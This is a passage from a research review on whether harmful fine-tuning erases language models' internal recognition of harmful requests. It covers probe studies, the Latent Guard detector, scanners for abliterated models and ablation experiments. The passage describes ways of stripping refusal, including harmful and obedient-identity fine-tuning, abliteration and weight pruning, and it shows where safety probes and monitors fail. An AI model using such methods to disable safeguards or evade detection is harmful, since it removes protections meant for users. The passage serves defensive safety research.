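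Li and colleagues also included the response in their activations. In 12 cells, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for a probe on the response and by 0.030 for one on the prompt. This is a small sample, but the direction makes sense because fine-tuning trains the model on responses and can change how it processes an answer more than how it processes the request. This alone could explain a good part of the gap between the ten-point fall and the small losses in prompt-only tests.

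Even within the prompt, the choice of token matters. Lee and colleagues probed the last token and seem to have used the chat template, so that token probably belongs to the template. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that a probe trained there may partly detect that the model is about to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning removes this refusal signal, so the probe's scores should shift towards harmless, as they apparently did. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens of raw text without a template, where an upcoming refusal should have less influence. Nobody has run both measurements on the same fine-tuned models, so this explanation remains untested.

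The amount of training explains little of the drop in AUC. Distillation on 800,000 samples lowered the frozen probes' AUC on XSTest by at most 0.011, whereas refusal training on 256 examples lowered that of ordinary probes by 0.048 to 0.097 on the same prompts. The content of the training seems to matter more. In Duan's repair tests, harmfulness probes degraded mainly after updates on safety data and lost only 0.017 after a LoRA update on privacy data. Refusal training teaches the model to react to alarming requests, and it may push XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts towards the unsafe ones. That would lower AUC more on these prompts than on ordinary instructions.

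This doesn't explain every difference. Duan's refusal-compliance probe also used XSTest, and it was the most stable of the four. Bakker and Louizos modeled their experiment on Duan's and found clear losses on the same prompts. Their smaller model was Qwen2.5-3B and Duan's was Gemma-2-2B-it, but they also found losses on the 7B model that both studies used. The fine-tuning data and how the prompts were split could both contribute to the difference.

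The choice of layer can affect how robust a probe looks. Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on his training groups, usually in the middle or later part of the network. Bakker and Louizos averaged over six fixed layers, so one bad layer could lower the result. Quantizing the 3B model, for example, hurt their ordinary probes mainly at one layer. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) compares models that fine-tuning had made misbehave in different ways. Probes for harmful behaviour transferred above chance in all 30 pairings of one model's probe with another model, and they did best at layers 32 to 48. Layer choice does less to explain the result of Li and colleagues, who found the fall at every layer. However, they probed the outputs of attention or MLP modules, and the three large frozen-probe tests do not show whether such outputs are less stable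 than the residual stream.

A probe's threshold can fail on a new set of prompts even without fine-tuning. Tsatsos set a threshold at which the base models' probes flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. In the same models, it flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because these received lower scores. If a fine-tuned model is tested on different prompts from those used to train the probe, the update may not be the cause of a drop in accuracy. Isolating the update's effect requires the original model's accuracy on the same test prompts. Li and colleagues reported accuracy for both the original model and the fine-tuned versions.

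## Studies in which refusal is lost but harmful requests can still be told apart

A frozen probe can fail on a model that still separates harmful from harmless requests, or succeed on a model that answers both. Researchers therefore have to measure separability and behaviour in the same fine-tuned model to find out whether it has stopped recognizing harm. They have mostly found that the requests stay separable after harmful fine-tuning, with exceptions at certain layers and token positions, and in some models altered in other ways.

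### A harmfulness score after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used the models themselves to generate the harmful answers in their fine-tuning data. They subtracted the refusal direction from the models' activations on harmful instructions, which made the models answer. They then fine-tuned on 50 to 400 pairs of instructions and answers, computing the loss only on the answers.

The measure of recognition was Δ, the cosine score at the last token of the instruction, averaged over all layers. Δ is positive when an instruction lies closer to the mean of the harmful group than to that of the harmless group. After fine-tuning, the model accepted harmful instructions that were not in its training data, but their average Δ hardly changed, even with 400 training examples.

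This would be expected if the model still recognizes harm but no longer acts on it, but the experiment leaves several gaps. Zhao and colleagues give no refusal rate for the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how much refusal was lost. They don't say whether they recomputed the two means after fine-tuning, so the result could correspond to either a frozen or a retrained probe. They report Δ only for harmful instructions, so the score would not show whether harmless instructions had drifted towards the harmful group, making the two harder to separate. Averaging over all layers could also hide a loss in the last few.

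Zhao and colleagues also measured activations at the last template token, which in the original models mostly reflect whether the model will refuse. They took the difference between activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted after fine-tuning and activations for accepted harmless instructions. Adding this difference to the middle-layer activations of other harmless instructions still caused refusals at a high rate, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. Fine-tuning seems to leave some of the refusal signal, but too little to cause a refusal on its own.

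### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness score survives fine-tuning, it could serve as a safeguard in fine-tuned models. Zhao and colleagues used the score to build a detector called Latent Guard. It computes Δ while the model processes a request and flags the request if Δ is positive, before the model generates a response. It needs no second model, and computing the means takes only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

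They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The test cases were harmful requests that the chat model had accepted, either as written or in one of three jailbreak forms, and harmless requests from XSTest that it had refused. The table gives accuracy on the models before any harmful fine-tuning.

| Chat model and detector | Random-looking suffix | Persuasion | Role-play template | Plain harmful, accepted | Harmless, refused |
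|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2, Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3, Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2, Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

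Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. The column for plain harmful requests is the most relevant to recognition. In Llama 2, nearly all the harmful requests that the model accepted still had a positive score, so it had mostly failed to act on what it recognized. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the accepted requests fell on the harmless side, so the models may not have recognized the harm in those requests. Both failures therefore seem to occur even without fine-tuning.

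The comparison favours Latent Guard because its examples came partly from the same collections as the test cases. Latent Guard did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. Its three versions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe messages and the accuracy on unsafe ones) of 54% to 58%, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 73% of the unsafe messages but also flagged 65% of the safe ones.

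The Qwen2 version of the score detected only 20% to 51% of the harmful texts in each category of OpenAI's moderation dataset. When Zhao and colleagues added a few harmful examples from that dataset, such as 50 from one category, detection rose to between 83% and 95%. They didn't report false alarms for this test, and the added examples may have increased those too. The score's dependence on familiar examples limits what the fine-tuning result can show, because they tested the fine-tuned models on the kinds of instruction that the score handles well.

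### Retrained probes on models that comply

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports numerical results for both behaviour and probes. The researchers fine-tuned a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and two general Llama instruct models (3.1 8B and 3.2 3B) on 300 general harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on quantized weights for two epochs. They tested the models by asking for harmful code and had a judge model rate each response from 1 to 5. The harmful rate is the share of responses rated 3 or higher, a looser standard than the one Qi and colleagues used.

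| Model | HarmBench (cyber), before → after | RMCBench, before → after | MalwareBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.1% → 98.5% | 25.8% → 97.2% | 30.7% → 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% → 97.0% | 73.0% → 97.8% | 78.1% → 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% → 97.5% | 82.0% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 88.4% |

The loss of refusal is clearest on HarmBench, because the two Llama models already complied with most requests from the other two benchmarks before fine-tuning.

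For every layer, the researchers trained one probe on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one. Each probe used activations at the last prompt token of 300 harmful and 300 benign requests from CySecBench, a cybersecurity dataset, with five-fold cross-validation. The AUC curves were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, and in the late layers of all three fine-tuned models the AUC stayed above 0.97. These models complied with almost every harmful request on HarmBench, so their probes can hardly have relied on an upcoming refusal. Probes on the original models at this token could have relied on one.

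The researchers caution that probes trained separately on each model show only that harmfulness is still linearly readable. A probe retrained on the fine-tuned model may use any direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, but the model's later layers may still depend on the original direction.

Their own measurements suggest that the direction did change. Across five models (the original three, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Mistral-7B-v0.2), the direction pointing from benign to harmful requests rotated by an average of 54.4° after harmful fine-tuning. The angle was 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B, about twice the largest rotation Tsatsos measured after distillation. These estimates use only 48 harmful and 48 benign requests, so sampling noise may account for part of the angle.

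The AUC can be above 0.97 despite a large rotation. An AUC this close to 1 also changes little when the classes become less separated. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread, an AUC of 0.9999 corresponds to a separation d′ of about 5.3. Removing 42% of that separation would still leave d′ at 3.1 and the AUC at 0.985. Harmful fine-tuning could therefore have removed much of the separation between the two classes without visibly lowering the curves.

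One candidate for the missing part is the refusal signal. Suppose the original direction is the sum of a harmfulness component of length H and a perpendicular refusal component of length R. If fine-tuning removes only the refusal component, the direction turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = R/H

A turn of 54.4° would require the refusal component, R, to be 1.4 times the harmfulness component, H, and a turn of 72° would require it to be 3.1 times H. These ratios are plausible if the researchers measured the direction at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. The harmfulness component alone would then have been enough to produce the high AUC.

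The researchers' defence, SafeHold, fits this explanation. During harmful fine-tuning, it also trains the model on eight fixed harmful prompts, keeping the probabilities for the first response token close to the original model's and teaching a complete refusal. It sets no target for internal activations. SafeHold reduced the average harmful rate over five models and three benchmarks from 95.1% to 23.1%, and the average rotation from 54.4° to 20.4°. But it may also keep the model closer to the original in ways unrelated to refusal, which would also reduce the rotation.

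### From recognizing harm to completing a refusal

A model can recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it, either at the first word of its answer or later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measured failure at the first word by summing the probabilities of 22 typical refusal openings. On the same 48 harmful requests, the total was between 0.52 and 0.92 in the five original models and fell to between 0.03 and 0.07 after harmful fine-tuning. The list doesn't cover every possible refusal, but the original models used its phrases often enough to make the drop meaningful.

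The fine-tuned models could still refuse. On average, they fully refused 59% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4% for the original models. The researchers don't explain this increase. XSTest's safe prompts contain many alarming words, so the fine-tuned models may now refuse based more on such words than on harm. If so, they fail to distinguish some harmless requests from harmful ones, even though probes separated the CySecBench requests almost perfectly.

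Different training data can also cause the failure at different points. Leong, Cheng and colleagues made an early case for this in *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), where they divided refusal into three stages: recognizing the harmful request, opening with a refusal, and completing the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat using two methods from Qi and colleagues, one with ten harmful requests and harmful answers, the other with ten examples of the "absolutely obedient agent". On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness score rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 in both cases.

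Their internal activations differed. Leong and colleagues computed the safety direction for each layer of the original model, at the last input token, and applied it as a frozen probe to both fine-tuned models:

- After training on harmful answers, the probe separated the prompts well in the middle layers but much worse beyond layer 19.
- After training on the obedient identity, its performance stayed close to that on the original model at every layer.

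Leong and colleagues also found that training on harmful answers moved activations on harmful prompts much further than those on harmless prompts, while identity training moved both by similar amounts. They concluded that identity training had moved activations at right angles to the safety direction. Equal distances don't establish this, because activations could also move equally far along that direction. The stable probe results are better evidence for their conclusion.

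The drop in the probe's performance beyond layer 19 is weaker evidence that the model no longer recognizes harmful requests. Leong and colleagues counted the translation of harmful features into refusal signals as part of the first stage, and they probed the last input token, where a refusal signal would be strong, so the drop could reflect a weaker refusal signal. They also didn't retrain the probe, so the drop could occur because the direction separating harmful from harmless requests rotated. Rotation is more likely given that, in other models, retrained probes kept a late-layer AUC above 0.97 after harmful fine-tuning. The frozen probes of Lee and colleagues also mostly kept a high AUC.

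To test the last stage, Leong and colleagues started each model's answer with a refusal and let it continue. Both fine-tuned models often went on to produce harmful content. The identity-trained model did so almost every time, whichever refusal came first, even though it had kept the clearest distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. A system prompt encouraging safe behaviour helped both models somewhat.

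*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found a similar failure without supplying the opening. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples from CyberStrike, a dataset about cyberattacks, and grouped 110 HarmBench requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal:

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusal followed by harmful content |
|---|---|---|
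| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

In 83 of the 110 cases, the CyberStrike model began to refuse and then complied. The version trained on general harmful data had only a 5% probability of opening with a refusal, although this was measured on different requests. Neither a probe on the prompt nor the probability of the first words would have revealed most of the CyberStrike model's harmful answers.

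### Evidence that the separation weakens

Benign training may also weaken safety-relevant signals. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on the maths problems of GSM8K, which raised its harmful rate (again counting ratings of 3 or more) by 8.7 percentage points. Training on a version with the same stories, but with questions that only required copying a word from the text, lowered the rate by 2.2 points. The increase therefore depended on learning to solve the problems, not just on exposure to the text.

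Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning switched off, the chat template contains an empty reasoning block, and Yan and colleagues probed a line break inside it. After the maths training, the average probe score at this token beyond layer 22 fell 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188. They interpret this as the template doing less to keep the model safe.

Yan and colleagues chose this position because it showed the largest gap between harmful requests that the original model refused and harmful requests that it answered. The two numbers therefore probably measure the refusal signal, and a smaller gap between two groups of harmful requests does not measure how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Choosing the largest gap also probably made the starting value too high, so some decline would be expected in any new measurement. They report that the fine-tuned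 model distinguished harmful inputs less well, but they give no number.

They also tried to link changes in activations to changes in behaviour. They selected MLP entries associated with refusal and measured how much their values shrank on harmful requests (δ_safe) and how much they grew on maths problems (δ_math). They combined the two in a harmonic mean:

RAS = 2 · δ_safe · δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

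Within each of four models, reciprocal activation shift (RAS) was correlated with the change in harmful rate over the course of training. The correlation averaged 0.65, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen MLP entries. Most of the predictive power came from how strongly the entries responded to maths. δ_math alone had an average correlation of 0.54, while δ_safe alone averaged only 0.08, with a sign that differed between models. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that harmful answers increased because safety-related activations shrank.

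In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the researchers also used probes on the original models to select thousands of MLP neurons that respond to harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the activation of 44% to 55% of them, depending on the model. About half would fall if fine-tuning changed the neurons at random, so although these drops could suggest damaged features, they don't show that fine-tuning suppressed the neurons as a group.

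The broadest comparison comes from *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), which Google lists among its research publications. It introduces a scanner that measures the separation between harmful and benign content in units of σ and compares the direction with that of a reference model. The study covers 14 model configurations from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Some are "abliterated", meaning that someone edited the weights to remove the refusal direction. It describes four patterns:

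| Type of model | Separation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent (base models, Dolphin variants) | 0.5–1.4σ | – |
| Abliterated Llama 3.1 | 3.33σ | Cosine 0.30 with the original |
| Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54σ | Cosine 0.84 with the original |
| DarkIdol 1.2, fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45σ | Preserved |

DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests despite having the largest separation in the table. In the study, such models count as undetectable from activations alone. Abliteration removes refusal by editing the weights directly, and base models never learned to refuse, so DarkIdol is the clearest case in the table of fine-tuning that removes refusal.

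Across all 14 configurations, larger separation tended to go with less compliance (correlation −0.546, p = 0.043). With only 14 data points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be strong or almost zero. The rank correlation was −0.423, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Compliance was also a rough estimate, based on 20 prompts per model. For a model that complies half the time, an estimate from 20 prompts is typically off by about 11 percentage points by chance.

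The separations are uncertain too. Their 95% intervals have a median width of 3.4σ, which is larger than the 2.1σ difference between abliterated Llama 3.1 and DarkIdol. The correlation also includes base models, which have a small separation and comply because they had no safety training. It could therefore reflect the difference between models with and without safety training, and provide little evidence of what fine-tuning does to an aligned model.

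The low values for base models conflict with the findings of Weng and colleagues, whose probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in base models as in instruct models. If σ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, 0.5σ to 1.4σ corresponds to an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.84. Tsatsos measured 0.88 to 0.93 in his base models. The gap may arise because the scanner's measure includes the refusal signal, which would enlarge the separation in instruct models. Different prompts or a less well-fitted direction could also explain it.

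### Lost recognition or lost use

Retrained probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests very well in three models that had stopped refusing. This is the best evidence here that harmful fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses the distinction, rather than erasing it. The obedient-agent model and DarkIdol add support from very different training data. The CyberStrike model also adds support, because it opens with a refusal and so has evidently detected something objectionable about the request.

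Most of the evidence that models lose the ability to recognize harmful requests comes from measurements that are also affected by refusal. These include the frozen probes beyond layer 19 in Llama 2, the template token in Qwen3-4B, and possibly the σ values of base models. Llama 3 and Qwen2 provide less ambiguous evidence. Before any fine-tuning, they accepted some plain harmful requests, many of which scored as harmless at the instruction token, where refusal has less influence. The high refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts after harmful fine-tuning also suggests that models may lose finer distinctions while still separating cyberattacks from ordinary requests. Retraining a probe on the same fine-tuned models, using matched prompts such as XSTest's, would test this directly.

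## Controls for what the probes read

Probes can usually still separate harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning, but they may be relying on the prompts' wording, which fine-tuning doesn't change. If only the harmful prompts contain words such as "bomb", a probe could separate the two sets in almost any language model, including one that has lost everything it learned from safety training. A stable AUC is therefore evidence about safety features only if the probe detects more than wording. Probing at different tokens helps distinguish harm from an upcoming refusal, but wording requires separate controls.

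### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The gap between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

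selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have memorised most of its answers, even though the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. On the second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

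Critics doubt that the control task measures only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task by returning the tag each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that control accuracy shouldn't depend on the representation if it comes only from the probe. Yet in the ELMo experiment, control accuracy fell from 71% in the first layer to about 65% in the second. The control task therefore also measures how easily a probe can identify words from the activations.

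The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control for probes on whole prompts in which each prompt gets a random label. A probe trained on these labels will be about 50% accurate on held-out prompts. This control can't distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects wording, because a probe that only detects the word "bomb" would also do much better on the real labels than on random ones.

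### Classifiers that see only the text

A text-only baseline tests how well wording alone predicts the labels. One common version counts the words in each prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts (a weighting called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common class.

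On popular datasets, probes have little room to beat a text-only baseline. Lee and colleagues found that word counts alone separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC of 0.992. Wei and colleagues used the same two datasets when they found that about half of all attention heads scored above 0.95. Lee and Kondor measured scores of 0.90 to 0.98 for text classifiers that detect toxicity and jailbreaks.

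When a probe and a text classifier perform equally well, the probe may be detecting either harm or wording, and the test can't tell which. A probe that performs better may still be detecting only wording, because the text classifier may have had too few examples. In Lee and Kondor's toxicity test, the text classifier's AUC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. A probe needs fewer examples because the model already learned in pretraining that words such as "pistol" and "rifle" are related, which a word count can't use. A classifier trained on the average of the model's token vectors, taken before the first layer, would be a stronger baseline because those vectors include such similarities without any processing of the sentence.

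### Varying wording and harm separately

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues tested whether probes for malicious prompts rely on surface patterns. They probed the last layer of seven aligned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two classes. Its accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from single words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%.

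They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and tested them on collections the probes had not seen. The ranges cover the seven models:

| Test set | Accuracy after training on BeaverTails | Accuracy after training on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

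In six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones, so a misplaced threshold alone doesn't explain these results. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. Shah and colleagues saw a milder failure on unfamiliar prompts, a 25-point drop.

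To vary harm while keeping the wording similar, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless and keep the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

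These probes relied on phrasing and alarming words, but the models may still represent harm. Phrasing predicted the labels in the training data about as well as harm did, so fitting the probes did not favour harm over phrasing. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly were safe, and the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly. The researchers concluded that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect it. However, the models could also have relied partly on the wording of these prompts, so asking them about the cleaned prompts would have been more informative.

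The better words alone separate the test requests, the less weight a high AUC after fine-tuning deserves. This applies, for example, to the late-layer values above 0.97 on cybersecurity requests in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

### Probes against text on XSTest and OR-Bench

Tsatsos partly answers this criticism. He trained his probes on XSTest, where the same alarming words occur in safe and unsafe prompts, and compared them with four text-only measures. Prompt length had an AUC of 0.508, close to guessing. Single words reached 0.679, and adding word pairs barely helped. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and beat it on every held-out group of prompts in all four base models.

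On OR-Bench, which neither kind of classifier had seen, the best text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20:

| Base model | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Alpaca prompts flagged | Toxic prompts flagged at XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
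| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

Every column uses the probe's normal threshold of zero except the last, which uses the threshold at which the probe flags 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

The Llama probe flagged 35% of the alarming but harmless prompts and only 1% of the Alpaca prompts. It seems to respond largely to how harmful a request appears, which differs from both its wording alone and its actual harm. Some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors, since OR-Bench uses automated moderation to decide which prompts are harmless. When Tsatsos used Alpaca as the harmless class and kept the same toxic prompts, every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.944. The choice of harmless prompts can therefore make a mediocre detector look excellent.

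Refusal is an unlikely explanation for these scores, because Tsatsos trained the probes on base models without a chat template.

### What base models can already separate

The comparison with base models measures how much of the separation comes from alignment. Lee and colleagues trained new probes on the base and aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two OLMo-2 models. Both versions received the same tokens, including the chat template, so only the weights differed. They again took all the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the harmful and benign prompts are more alike in wording than those from AdvBench and Alpaca.

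| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.834–0.846 |
| Probes on base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| Probes on aligned models | 0.946–0.976 |

The aligned model did better at all four depths in all three pairs, by 0.026 to 0.043. Even this small gain may come from signs at the last token of an upcoming refusal, rather than from better recognition of harm. The results in *False Sense of Security* also suggest that alignment adds little. Probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails were 33% to 47% accurate on AdvBench in three base models, and 34% to 43% accurate in their aligned versions.

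Assuming Gaussian scores, AUC can be converted to class separation in standard deviations, which makes the effects easier to compare. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, the separation is about 2.7 for the aligned model and about 2.25 for the base model. A text classifier using only word counts reaches about 1.4. Alignment therefore accounts for roughly a sixth of the aligned model's separation, and the text classifier reaches about half of it without a language model.

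Lee and colleagues conclude that the separability that survives harmful fine-tuning comes from pretraining. Tsatsos's results support this, since his probes from base models still worked on models that developers later trained from them. A fine-tuned model could thus lose everything that alignment added and still have an AUC above 0.9. The base model provides a floor for judging the loss:

share of gain kept = [AUC(fine-tuned) − AUC(base)] / [AUC(aligned) − AUC(base)]

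Suppose a retrained probe at layer 14 of a fine-tuned Llama reached an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.972 in the aligned model and 0.944 in the base model. This drop of 0.022 would leave only about a fifth of the gain from alignment. Estimating this share would require more than 200 prompts per class, because at that sample size each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01.

In the separate test on new Llama prompts after harmful fine-tuning, a text baseline that used word counts and never used the model reached an AUC of 0.813. The weakest frozen probe was barely better, at 0.824.

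### Low false-alarm rates and new benchmarks

A probe that outperforms a text-only baseline on average may still fail in the cases that matter for monitoring. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) examined nine aligned models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters on prompts from seven safety benchmarks. They scored the last prompt token at each layer in three ways: with a logistic regression, by distance from each class mean, and by similarity to the nearest training prompts. Their method, Geometry-Lite, summarises how these scores change across layers in 39 numbers and fits a final logistic regression to those numbers.

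| Probe | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at 3% false alarms | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Logistic regression scores from all layers | 0.954 | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 75.0% |

Despite its high AUC, the single-layer probe missed more than 40% of harmful prompts at a 3% false-alarm rate. A difference of 0.014 in AUC corresponds to eight percentage points in detection rate. A similarly small loss of AUC after fine-tuning could therefore matter a good deal when the probe is used as an alarm.

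Geometry-Lite's summaries of how far a prompt lies on the harmful or harmless side, and for how many layers, gave an AUC of 0.954 by themselves, compared with 0.900 for summaries of movement towards the harmful side from one layer to the next. A prompt thus tends to stay on one side through much of the network, so neighbouring layers largely provide the same evidence. The drops in probe accuracy that Li and colleagues found at all 32 layers are therefore not 32 independent findings.

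Sim and Park also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. Their best single-layer probe averaged an AUC of 0.842, a much smaller failure than Wang and colleagues found. The varied training data probably helped, and a misplaced threshold doesn't lower AUC. On the three hardest benchmarks, scoring by distance from the class means gave an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.825 for logistic regression, although logistic regression was clearly better on familiar data.

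Sim and Park explain the reversal by how well each method's separation carries over. On these three benchmarks, logistic regression kept 31% of its training separation and the direction between class means kept 92%. Much of that contrast comes from the starting values, since the two methods ended up close together. Logistic regression fell from 2.80 to 0.85 and the class-mean direction from 1.06 to 0.95. Because they measured the starting values on the prompts used for fitting, some of the fall is probably ordinary overfitting and would have occurred on new prompts from the same benchmarks.

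### Controls for a before-and-after study

Researchers studying fine-tuning can build most of these controls into their data. Bajwa and Poesio did this for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detects agreement would misclassify them. The equivalent for safety is to include harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. If the activations include responses, as they did for Li and colleagues, the benign class also needs refusals.

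Four further comparisons would make a change in probe accuracy easier to interpret:

- A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same prompts as the probe, shows how much of the score wording could explain. Its score stays the same after fine-tuning.
- The base model, given the same tokens, shows how much separation existed before alignment.
- A second prompt set, which the researcher runs through both the original and the fine-tuned model, separates the effect of new prompts from the effect of fine-tuning.
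- Probes for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is a question, show whether fine-tuning affects safety features more than others.

The last comparison adapts the control task to fine-tuning. Tsatsos used a version of it when he measured the rotation of 38 unrelated directions. It would be especially useful for Li and colleagues' result. If frozen probes for unrelated labels had also lost ten points at every layer, the drop would reflect a general shift in the activations and would no longer point to safety features in particular as the cause of the lost refusals.

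## Interventions on the representations themselves

Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers have changed models directly and checked whether the models still refuse. They have removed the heads that probes ranked highest, copied the original model's activations into a damaged one, and kept activations from shifting during fine-tuning. In one experiment, they added the probe to the training objective.

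### Removing heads and weights

If the heads with the most accurate probes produced the refusals, removing them should make a model comply and do little other damage. Wei and colleagues removed between 10 and 300 of the highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-chat, but this damaged safety less than removing individual weights at the same cost in general ability. They ranked the weights by their importance for a given kind of text. For a weight W(i, j) and the model's loss L on that text, the score is:

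importance = |W(i, j) · ∂L/∂W(i, j)|

One study scored each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. It ranked the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then removed those that ranked high only on the first. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

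The second ranking, which scores weights by their importance for other text, was essential. When Wei and colleagues ignored it and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, accuracy dropped to about 35%. The probe ranking doesn't exclude heads that matter for other text, and removing a whole head is cruder than removing single weights, so the comparison was not quite even.

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, used probe accuracy to select heads for a different ability, reasoning, to test whether refusal depends on it. For every head, they trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless questions and another to separate correct from incorrect answers to commonsense questions. They then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose commonsense probes were most accurate, by setting to zero the weights these heads use to read their input. They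 used Llama Guard 3 to classify the models' responses as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy, before → after | Safe responses, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

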